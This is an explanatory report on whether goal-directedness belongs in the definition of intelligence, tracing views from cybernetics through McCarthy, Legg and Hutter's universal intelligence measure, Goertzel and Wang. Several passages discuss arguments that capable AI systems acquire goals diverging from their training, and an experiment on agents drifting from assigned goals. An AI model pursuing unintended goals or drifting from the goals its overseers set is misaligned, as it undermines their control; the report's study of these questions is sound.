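# Whether Goal-Directedness Belongs in the Definition of Intelligence

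## What the question asks

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed definition of intelligence, and one of their longest-running disagreements is about goals. A goal is a state of affairs or a constraint that a system acts to bring about or maintain, such as a room at 20 degrees, a won game, or a sink of dishes washed with none broken. Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Others define it by adaptation, learning or prediction, and think that a system works out its goals along the way or that an observer reads goals into it. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Pei Wang of Temple University, both computer scientists, have debated the question in print. Thórisson puts the handling of goals close to the centre of intelligence, while Wang defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, without mentioning goals.

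An idle language model shows why the matter is hard to settle. Developers build a language model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until it predicts text well. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as maximising the likelihood of the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text before it. Suppose the developers stop there and nobody types anything. Is the model intelligent if it could continue a proof or a sonnet from the first lines but is currently doing nothing?

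Using a pretrained model does not make its goal much easier to identify. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes using pretrained models to imitate people in conversation. The model was given a transcript that ended at the next speaker's name, with no instruction, and continued it. One of the paper's formats opens with a line stating what the user wants. That goal belongs to the person the model is imitating, and it is far from obvious that the model has it too.

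The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that AI wants nothing and that a model nobody prompts will sit there until the end of time. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports behavior that looks rather different. Szeider ran six leading models of mid-2025 three times each, feeding a model's closing note from one cycle into the next, and told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." In seven of the 18 runs, including every run of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the model immediately laid out a project and worked on it through all ten cycles. In one run, o3 started from ant colonies, came up with a "negative pheromone" for an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote the mathematics and a simulation it could not run, and ended by listing four bugs in the code. In the other 11 runs, the model turned to its own nature or thought processes.

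Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture. The set-up is also a problem, because the same opening text described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is a loose task. The models had also had further training as assistants. The loop kept them running, and without it Boudry's description would fit them well enough.

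### Three claims about goals

People who say that intelligence involves goals may mean different things, and they often treat an argument for one claim as support for the others.

People who say that intelligence involves goals may mean that goals are part of what intelligence is, which this report calls the definitional claim. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defends a version of it, counting motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience as the four properties that together make an agent intelligent. The paper argues that a purely predictive model captures which symbols go together but does not rank the things it predicts, whereas acting towards a goal requires some states to count as better than others. The definitional claim is more common in AI than in psychology, judging by *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*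 (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Nine of its 18 definitions by AI researchers contain the word "goal", and a tenth has "ends". Of the 35 by psychologists, about five mention a goal, an end or a purpose. The gap is wide, though the collection is not a random sample.

The measurement claim is that intelligence can be measured only against goals. A test needs a standard of success, which looks very much like a goal, but it need not be the test-taker's goal. The psychologist Cyril Burt, whose definition Legg and Hutter include, wanted testers to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and interest. A bored child who completes a set of pattern puzzles correctly still gets the marks. So the measurement claim can be true while the definitional claim is false, just as measuring strength requires a weight to lift even though the weight is not part of the muscle. The same point applies to the language model.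 Its developers score its predictions and certainly have accurate prediction as a goal, but whether anything in the trained model aims at it is a separate question.

The acquisition claim is that intelligent systems tend to acquire goals. This is a prediction about what happens when people build capable machines. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states bluntly that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adjusting as circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the same site, argues that dogged pursuit of an objective seems to be an important ingredient in achieving anything hard. Its evidence is that tenacious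 people and institutions drive the solving of large problems in science and engineering. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, adds in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that what a system wants need not match what it was trained to pursue.

Eric Drexler disputes the analogy with living things in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). Evolution acted on whole organisms that had to survive to pass anything on, so self-preservation came before every other capacity. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform tasks. This seems a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default. It is a weaker objection to the argument from tenacity, because selection for performance on long, hard tasks could favour tenacity if it helps with them.

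Someone can consistently accept the acquisition claim and reject the definitional one, holding that intelligence usually comes with goals but that goals are not part of what intelligence is. It is also possible to accept the definitional claim and reject the acquisition claim, but only by distinguishing senses of "goal" that are easily confused.

### Handling goals and having them

A system may be good at working with goals without having any of its own. Goal-handling is the ability to accept, form, compare and change goals, wherever they come from. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, a short reply to Wang, Thórisson (2020) calls the ability to define, compare and change goals freely a hallmark of general intelligence. A system could have this ability and still take every final goal from somebody else.

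Ma and Narayanan need the distinction to make their position consistent. They require motivation, but they also write that an uncaring algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively, and they class the autonomous creation of new goals as a human property. These claims are compatible if the motivation can come from outside, as it does in their own thought experiment. A human gives a software agent a goal, such as earning a certain sum of money within a fixed time, and provides some help on request. The agent has to work out everything else, including what to sell, where to sell it, and when to drop a method that pays badly.

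Some definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection describe an ability to handle goals, while others assume that the system has goals of its own. David Poole and his co-authors give one of the first kind, describing an agent that is flexible to "changing goals". Robert Sternberg's "successful intelligence" is skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, which makes little sense for a system that wants nothing.

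How well a system handles a goal is a matter of degree, and researchers can observe it using a goal they supply. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari on which a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal scores zero, systems that can restate a goal but are easily redirected fall in between, and systems that keep a goal despite distractions score three. The levels don't depend on who chose the goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents managed an investment portfolio with a goal written into their instructions and were then exposed to a competing goal. In one setting, the experimenters switched the goal partway through. The longer the agents had spent on the interim goal, the further the goals they stated at the end departed from the original. This shows how well the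 agents kept a goal they were given, but not whether they had any others.

### Goals that nobody handed over

A drive is a top-level goal that a designer or evolution gives a system from outside. Other goals have no such source, or no obvious one. Writers who say that a system "has its own goals" can mean several things.

A derived goal is one that a system produces from goals it already has. Thórisson's example is a teacher who wants the afternoon free to write a paper, so she decides to finish grading before noon. Nobody else set the noon deadline, and it lapses if the teacher gives up on the paper.

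An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps to predict or explain its behaviour. For example, an observer might say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that any system has a goal when it is useful to think of it as having one. Observers also attribute goals to people and organisations, which, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes, often pursue goals that nobody has ever stated and that others infer from what they do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards a goal, is not an objective quantity and only indicates how well an observer's formal model fits the system.

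An emergent goal forms through a system's history or organisation without anyone setting it in advance. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people eating because they like tasty food, not because they plan to have more children. Natural selection favoured this liking because it went with nutrition and offspring. Whether the liking counts as emergent depends on the timescale, since it emerged over the history of the species but is a drive that each person has from birth.

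### What a working definition is for

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of definition in reply to the objection that intelligence is still too poorly understood to define. A dictionary definition records how people use a word. By that standard, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing, which is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission belongs. A working definition is a proposal about what to study or build. A laboratory needs this second kind, because it would make no progress with "whatever AI researchers have been doing" as its research aim.

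Thórisson compares a working definition to a searchlight and worries about what it leaves dark. Suppose psychologists defined cognitive development as the difference in a person's abilities between two points in time. They would compare test scores from both points and lose sight of the process of growth, which they had set out to understand. They could not detect this omission from their data. Leaving goals out of the definition of intelligence risks this kind of error if goals are essential, and including them risks another if they are incidental.

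To judge between candidates Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap laid down in 1950 for defining probability.

- Closeness to common usage. The definition has to fit a normal human being, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude things that most people would not call intelligent, such as a program that sorts a list.
- A sharp boundary. It should let people decide whether a system is intelligent, or how intelligent, without leaning on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking".
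- Fruitfulness. It should guide the design of a system, in particular by marking which features of human intelligence a builder has to reproduce and which can go.
- Simplicity. A simple concept is easier to use, which for Wang is the whole case for it.

The same four criteria are still in use. Chen (2026) applies them to six definitions, including reward optimisation and environmental adaptation. They cannot rank definitions mechanically, because each is a matter of degree, they often conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weight them subjectively. For example, Thórisson often prefers a long working definition when the subject is complicated, because a short one may leave out something essential. The demand for a sharp boundary also does not obviously favour either side of the dispute about goals. Anyone who puts "goal" into a definition has to explain what a goal is, and Sutton's question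 about the thermostat shows how quickly that gets difficult. "Adaptation" is no clearer on its own, since, as Thórisson remarks, even sand "adapts" to the bucket it is poured into.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang offers only a theory of what intelligence is and does not define AI. The objection has some force, because a theory that scored well on all four criteria might still be false, whereas a proposal about how to use a word can be judged by how useful it is.

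### Four test cases

Definitions of intelligence tend to agree about people but differ on more unusual cases. Four such cases are convenient for testing any definition, because each combines goals, ability and change in a different way.

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Someone sets the goal, and the device meets it reliably. They can change the goal by turning the dial, but only to another temperature. The thermostat does not learn, and it cannot do anything else.

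Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, but nobody set it a goal, and Thórisson points out that nobody can give it an arbitrary one. Species adapt, so defining intelligence by adaptation risks counting natural selection as intelligent. Wang excludes it by requiring that a single system adapt within its own lifetime, based on its past experience. In evolution, variations arise regardless of experience, and selection then keeps some of them.

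A fixed chess program follows rules and evaluations that its designers wrote, and it plays its thousandth game exactly as it would have played its first. It may beat every human opponent, but its only goal is to win at chess, and it cannot take up another. A spectator will say that it is trying to trap the queen, but if the program only searches through moves and scores positions, it may contain no such goal. In that case, the goal is attributed rather than derived.

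The last case is the language model without a task. Its training has finished, its parameters no longer change, and nobody has given it an instruction or a text to continue. It is nearly the opposite of the chess program, since it could pursue almost any goal that can be put into words, though with very uneven success, and is currently pursuing none.

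## Goals enter the definition, 1943 to 2010

Machines that correct their own errors, as a thermostat does, gave scientists a way to discuss purpose without first settling what a mind is. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device had to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth helped them draw a more general lesson from the work. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purpose is a legitimate scientific concept and that some machines have it. Their essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

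### Purpose as negative feedback

Their method considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, not what is inside it. Behaviour counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock was made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, because its owner can fire it at random.

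Negative feedback sets the torpedo apart. Suppose the ship lies ten degrees to the right of the torpedo's course. The sensors pick up signals from the ship, the steering turns the torpedo to the right, and the correction shrinks as the error does. If the ship changes course, a new error appears and the process repeats. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the feedback negative because the signals hold back movements that would otherwise go past the goal. With too little damping, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the machine misses. They noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further and further until the water spills.

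Scientists had long distrusted explanations by purpose, which seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback removes that worry. The rudder moves because of where the ship is now, not because of the collision that comes later.

The essay treats prediction as a refinement of purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without anticipating where the source will move. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The cat and the person predict in order to pursue something, so a system that forecast perfectly but did nothing would not belong on this part of the scale.

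"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not define intelligence, and its torpedo example shows why purpose alone would make a poor definition, since a torpedo is strongly goal-directed but good for only one thing. The essay also leaves open whether a goal is in the system or attributed by an observer. Its phrase "may be interpreted" suggests an attributed goal, and it admits that its definition is vague. Yet it also insists that the purpose of a voluntary human act is a physiological fact, because a person who lifts a glass selects the purpose and the muscles follow. The torpedo example also doesn't explain how a system can aim at something that does not exist yet. A torpedo can follow signals from a ship, but a mathematician receives none from an unwritten proof and needs some other way to register how far off it is.

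### A test without goals and a program that needs them

Alan Turing's 1950 test for intelligence does not require a machine to have goals. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, read the test as Turing's way around the difficulty of defining intelligence directly. The rules give the machine the goal of fooling the judge, but the judge assesses only the conversation, and nobody has to find out whether the machine actually has a goal. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that would pass by looking up each reply in an enormous table, even though it contained nothing resembling a goal.

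In the late 1950s, by contrast, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver. Its central method, means-ends analysis, looks for the difference between the present situation and a goal, so it cannot start until a programmer supplies the goal. The programmer also describes the present situation, lists the available actions and the conditions each one requires, and provides a table that links each kind of difference to the actions that reduce it.

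In an invented example, a robot in a kitchen has the goal of getting a parcel onto the kitchen table. The parcel is in a locked shed, and the key hangs on the kitchen wall.

1. The program compares the situation with the goal and finds that the parcel is in the wrong place. The table lists carrying as the action that changes where things are. Carrying the parcel requires an open shed, and the shed is locked, so the program sets up the subgoal of opening it.
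2. Unlocking turns a locked shed into an open one, but it requires the key, which the robot is not holding. Holding the key becomes the next subgoal.
3. The key is in the same room as the robot, so the robot can pick it up at once. With that subgoal met, the program returns to the one above it. The robot walks to the shed and unlocks it.
4. The shed is now open, and the robot can carry the parcel to the table. The program compares the situation with the goal again, finds no difference and stops.

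The subgoals are derived goals, so if somebody cancels the order for the parcel, the robot has no reason to fetch the key. The method also closes the gap in the feedback account, because the program measures its error against a stored description, which can describe something that does not exist. But the top-level goal is a drive that the programmer supplies along with the actions and the table, and the program never compares it with other goals or evaluates whether it is worth pursuing. Means-ends analysis also works poorly on puzzles in which the solver has to undo some progress on the way, such as a river crossing in which the boat must bring passengers back.

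Newell and Simon kept goals in their account of intelligence itself. Their 1976 formulation, as quoted by Legg and Hutter, requires behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adaptive to the demands of the environment, within limits of speed and complexity. It combines ends, adaptation and limited resources. Later writers separated these three elements and argued about which of them mattered.

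### McCarthy's definition and his doubts about defining

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". People in the field quote this definition more readily than any other, and Richard Sutton used it in 2020 in answer to Wang. The phrase "computational part" excludes abilities such as physical strength. If two climbers plan the same route equally well but only the one with stronger arms reaches the top, they differ in their ability to achieve the goal, not in their intelligence. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and to different degrees.

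He had earlier been less sure that a definition was worth having. His note *Defining intelligence* (1983) opens by calling the exercise "not very fruitful" for AI. He thought the field needed to identify separate mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience and logical inference, and to analyse each one. He attempted a definition anyway, putting quotation marks round every term he left undefined. He pointed out that physics does not define a charmed quark by an experimental procedure, and that a theory may connect with observation only as a whole. He expected the same to be true of the concepts around intelligence.

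The attempt has two clauses. The first requires an intelligent entity to be good at making sense of its circumstances, from what it perceives and what others tell it. The second requires it to be good at deciding what to do, "assuming it 'has' 'goals'". The order matters for the dispute because it puts understanding first, and McCarthy adds that successful action may demonstrate understanding but is not the same thing. Goals are an assumption of the second clause, and both "has" and "goals" are in quotation marks. Read strictly, the note requires that an intelligent entity would decide well if it had goals, but not that it has any. This is closer than the later definition to a claim about handling goals, and *Defining intelligence* leaves room for a system that understands its situation and wants nothing.

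### From ten definitions to one sentence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a more exact definition that could cover people, dogs, flies, robots and prediction algorithms. They started with the many definitions from psychology, chose ten that seemed to them to share a perspective, and looked for what the ten had in common.

Legg and Hutter found three common features in the definitions they reviewed. The definitions describe an individual who interacts with an environment. They connect intelligence with succeeding or profiting, which implies an objective of some kind. They also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual cannot know the environment fully in advance and so must cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combine these features in the definition they adopt: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

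Goals enter the definition at the step where Legg and Hutter infer them from success. Of the ten definitions, only Sternberg's mentions goals, though David Wechsler's refers to a person acting "purposefully". Five of the ten mention adapting or adjusting, so someone looking for a definition based on adaptation could have used much of the same evidence. Legg and Hutter's inference is still reasonable up to a point. One of the definitions requires adapting "adequately" and two require adapting effectively or successfully, and such words presuppose some standard. But the standard need not be the individual's own, as the example of the bored child with the pattern puzzles showed.

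In discussing tests for animals, they also point out that the choice of standard can go badly wrong. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Some definitions of intelligence list abilities. One, in a statement signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter answer that their own definition already covers these abilities, because they help people achieve goals, and that a machine might succeed using abilities no human has. For them, intelligence is the effect of such abilities rather than the possession of any particular set.

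### Why an intelligence might need an objective

Legg and Hutter also argue directly for including goals. They write that an agent with no objective to apply its intelligence to, or no wish to affect its surroundings, could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense". But nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. The concrete kind of intelligence that interests them therefore appears only when an agent actively pursues an objective.

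This argument supports the measurement claim fairly well, but it fails to support the definitional claim because they begin by conceding that an intelligence without an objective might exist. To reach the stronger conclusion, they would have to add that a property without observable effects is not a property, and they decline to do so. When critics complain that their account leaves out consciousness and the soul, they reply that such things matter for building powerful machines only if they affect performance, and they explicitly distinguish this from denying that such things exist.

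Their view of definitions weakens the argument further. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. If randomness were defined by a particular set of tests, a non-random sequence built to pass them would qualify. So one should define the concept cleanly, then look for better tests without changing the definition. By that standard, the inability to observe an idle intelligence is a problem with testing and doesn't justify writing an objective into the definition.

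The premise about observation is also open to question. An agent with no objective of its own can still respond when someone else supplies one, as the idle language model would if a user typed the first lines of a sonnet.

Their position is stronger if the sentence is a working definition. Legg and Hutter say they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and for that purpose an intelligence that never does anything is of little use. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness would count in their favour, but it would not show that goals are part of what intelligence is. Legg returned to the subject in 2020 with a commentary on Wang's paper.

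### The formula

Anyone measuring the intelligence of arbitrary machines needs a way to communicate a goal to each one. Building in a goal would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining it in words would work only for agents that understand language. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as animal trainers do. Each reward is a number from the environment that shows how good the agent's current situation is, and they define the agent's goal as getting as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense this goal never changes, just as a dog's goal may always be another treat, but in a broader sense it can be anything, since the environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or tossing a ball.

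One of their examples is a game with two coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results will do better by switching to a different guess.

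The score of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over environments μ

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
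- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, a universal Turing machine that Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight.
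- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

The cap on total reward addresses how to compare agents that earn reward at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every cycle after that. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Researchers commonly handle this by discounting later rewards at a chosen rate, but a discount of 5 per cent a step makes an agent ignore almost everything more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want such an adjustable setting in their definition, so they let each environment spread a limited amount of reward over time in its own way.

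The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average, so simple environments count for more. The average is important because a more intelligent agent can do worse than a less intelligent one in a single case. In another of their examples, a stranger offers a player twenty banknotes one at a time and hands over each note to which the player answers "yes". A sensible player learns to say "yes" every time, but at the thirteenth note the stranger shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

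An example with three invented environments, leaving out all others, shows how the sum works. The example assumes that their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Any real environment would need a far longer program, but these lengths give convenient weights.

| Agent | Reward at weight 0.5 | Reward at weight 0.25 | Reward at weight 0.125 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
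| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Perfect predictor that never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and the generalist scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. The generalist wins narrowly because it is useful in all three environments. If the specialist earned 0.93 in its best environment, it would win despite being nearly useless in the other two. Legg and Hutter expect breadth to win more clearly in the full sum. They argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually picks the best. The fixed chess program among the four test cases would score no higher than Deep Blue.

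The predictor's score of zero depends on the assumption that doing nothing earns no reward, which is not true everywhere, since the full set includes environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The score also depends on what counts as an action. If the predictor's forecasts are entered as guesses in the coin game, the same machine with the same knowledge collects the best available reward. Legg and Hutter discuss a formal test that works in much this way, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks for the next item in a series such as a, d, g, j. They object that it measures only passive ability, and that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". People who think of prediction as intelligence will regard the zero as a defect of the formula, while those who accept the definitional claim will regard it as correct. The formula cannot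 settle this disagreement because it already assumes that intelligence requires action.

The formula does not clearly require the agent to have a goal. The environment supplies the reward, and π is only a rule that maps histories to actions. In the game with fair coins, the ideal agent outputs "one head" forever, and it need not aim at money to do so. An agent that acts at random scores above zero, and so would Block's table. Legg and Hutter welcome the result for Block's table, since they do not care how an agent performs well. Although the sentence they started from mentions goals, they formalised success by a standard that the environment sets, which is the measurement claim.

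### Weights that depend on the machine

The shortest program for an environment depends on the computer that runs it. This is usually harmless for Kolmogorov complexity, because a short translation program lets one universal machine imitate another, so changing machines alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest restricting the choice to simple machines, and concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

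Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of machine can make any one environment dominate the measure. For any chosen environment, one can build a machine that runs it when the program is the single digit 1. Every other working program begins with a long string of zeros, followed by the code that an ordinary machine would use. The chosen environment then has a one-bit program and a weight of one half. If the string has more than ten zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001.

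Hibbard's machine reverses the ranking in the worked example. If it favours the environment in which the specialist earns 0.9, the specialist scores about 0.45 and the generalist about 0.30, even though neither agent has changed.

Weighting all environments equally would not remove the difficulty. In a finite version of the measure, Hibbard gave equal weight to all environments of the same size and considered those that never return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because an agent can learn nothing about such an environment's future from its past. So a useful measure has to favour some environments over others. *Universal Intelligence* heavily favours simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, although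 almost all environments are more complex than that. Hibbard thought this preference might be backwards, since the environments serve as test questions and longer programs pose harder ones. But infinitely many weights can add up to a finite total only if they shrink towards zero.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that drew environments at random as programs for one simple reference machine. This was the first and only machine the experimenters tried, and the results stayed qualitatively the same when they made minor changes to it. They took this as a hopeful sign but acknowledged that it was a single data point. The test bears on whether an ordinary choice of machine gives sensible results, while Hibbard's proof concerns a perverse choice, so the two are compatible.

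*Universal Intelligence* had listed objectivity among the merits of its measure, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", contradicting Hutter's own earlier paper. They were studying AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run and which gets the highest possible score when the same reference machine defines both the agent and the test. With an unlucky or hostile choice of machine, AIXI misbehaves drastically. In prediction, by contrast, changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. This is plausibly because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, and so corrects a bad starting assumption, while an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster may never open it and find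 out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also notes that requiring the machine to be simple relative to some other machine does not help much, since somebody then has to choose the other one.

This is a drawback of measuring intelligence by achievement. It does not refute the informal definition, which does not include weights, but making "a wide range of environments" precise requires a judgement about which environments matter.

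### Goertzel separates goals from environments

Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, made that judgement an explicit part of the measure. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines pragmatic general intelligence, which is meant to be closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems. Their intelligence is general to a degree but specialised for certain surroundings and goals.

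He started from the original's treatment of rewards as part of the environment, which Legg and Hutter had themselves called less than accurate. The universe does not reward particular agents, and they thought a better model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. They included the goal system in the environment for convenience. Chess played to win and chess played to lose therefore count as two different environments, and the agent has to discover from its rewards which one it is in. They had noticed the drawback when they discussed animals, where a poor result may mean that the animal could not solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

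In the version set out by Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a goal is a function that assigns a reward to a history, and the agent receives the goal as an input alongside its observations. Its score is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the interval is a suitable length for judging performance on the goal and 0 otherwise. Two seconds, for example, is too short to judge a chess player. V is the agent's expected reward for that goal in that environment over that interval. Neither ν nor γ has to come from Kolmogorov complexity.

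Suppose that chess is the only environment and that there are two possible goals, winning and losing as quickly as possible. A fixed chess program scores 0.9 on the first goal and 0 on the second, while a flexible player scores 0.6 on either. If winning has a weight of 0.9 and losing 0.1, the program's overall score is 0.81 and the player's is 0.6. With equal weights, the program's score falls to 0.45 and the player's stays at 0.6. The measure therefore reflects an agent's ability to accept a goal and work towards it, but not whether it can form goals, compare them or give them up.

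The problem with reference machines remains, because whoever uses the measure has to choose ν and γ and can choose them to favour a particular agent. But the choice is explicit, and Goertzel defines intelligence as relative to it from the start. People could debate which goals and environments belong in the weights for a hospital robot more easily than they could debate which universal Turing machine to use.

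He also offers an "efficient" version, which divides achievement by the computing resources used. An agent that does as well as another with half the resources scores twice as high. Legg and Hutter had already rejected this idea. They wrote that we would not consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They thought efficiency was worth measuring separately from intelligence.

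In his 2021 review, Goertzel treats achieving goals as only one aspect of intelligence that researchers can quantify, along with others he calls joy, growth and choice. He describes intelligence in general as open-ended and says that no single number or set of numbers can capture it. Later critics raised that point against every definition that starts from given goals.

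## Wang's definition by adaptation, 1995 to 2019

Pei Wang started from problems that ordinary computer programs cannot solve. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies which output should follow from each valid input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and has a computer run the algorithm. Wang points out that this method fails when nobody can specify the problem that exactly, nobody has an algorithm for it, or the computer lacks the time or memory to run one. People constantly face such problems, as when they choose a career or calm a quarrel, and mostly cope. Wang thought intelligence was this ability to cope, and the definition he proposed in 1995 mentions neither goals nor success.

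### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure.

- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to manage them and cannot simply spend them.
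- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while it is busy, and answers lose value with delay. A correct storm warning is useless after the storm.
- It is open. Nothing restricts what people may tell it or ask of it, as long as they use a form it can take in. It should respond reasonably even to a job beyond its present skills or to news that contradicts its beliefs.

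Wang's conditions require more than limited knowledge and time. Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality" also describes decisions made under those limits, but a system can satisfy it by accepting only the tasks it can manage, which Wang's conditions rule out. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little memory but always has enough for the sums it accepts.

Wang says that the system lacks sufficient knowledge and resources when it starts on a task, so solving the task later doesn't show that it had enough at the start. He is describing how the system works overall, since some of its tasks will be easy. Such a system cannot guarantee a correct or optimal answer, because the future may differ from its experience and it never has time to consider everything relevant.

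Wang uses "adaptation" to mean trying to predict what will happen from past experience, and trying to meet unlimited demands with limited resources. An attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. Suppose a gardener who has seen no frost in May for twenty years plants out beans in May and loses them to a freak frost. Planting them was still adaptive, because it fitted everything the gardener had experienced. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only reward, so an agent would score badly in environments whose patterns kept changing, however sensibly it learned.

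For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in an environment that never changes, and neither works in complete chaos. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes slowly enough to learn from.

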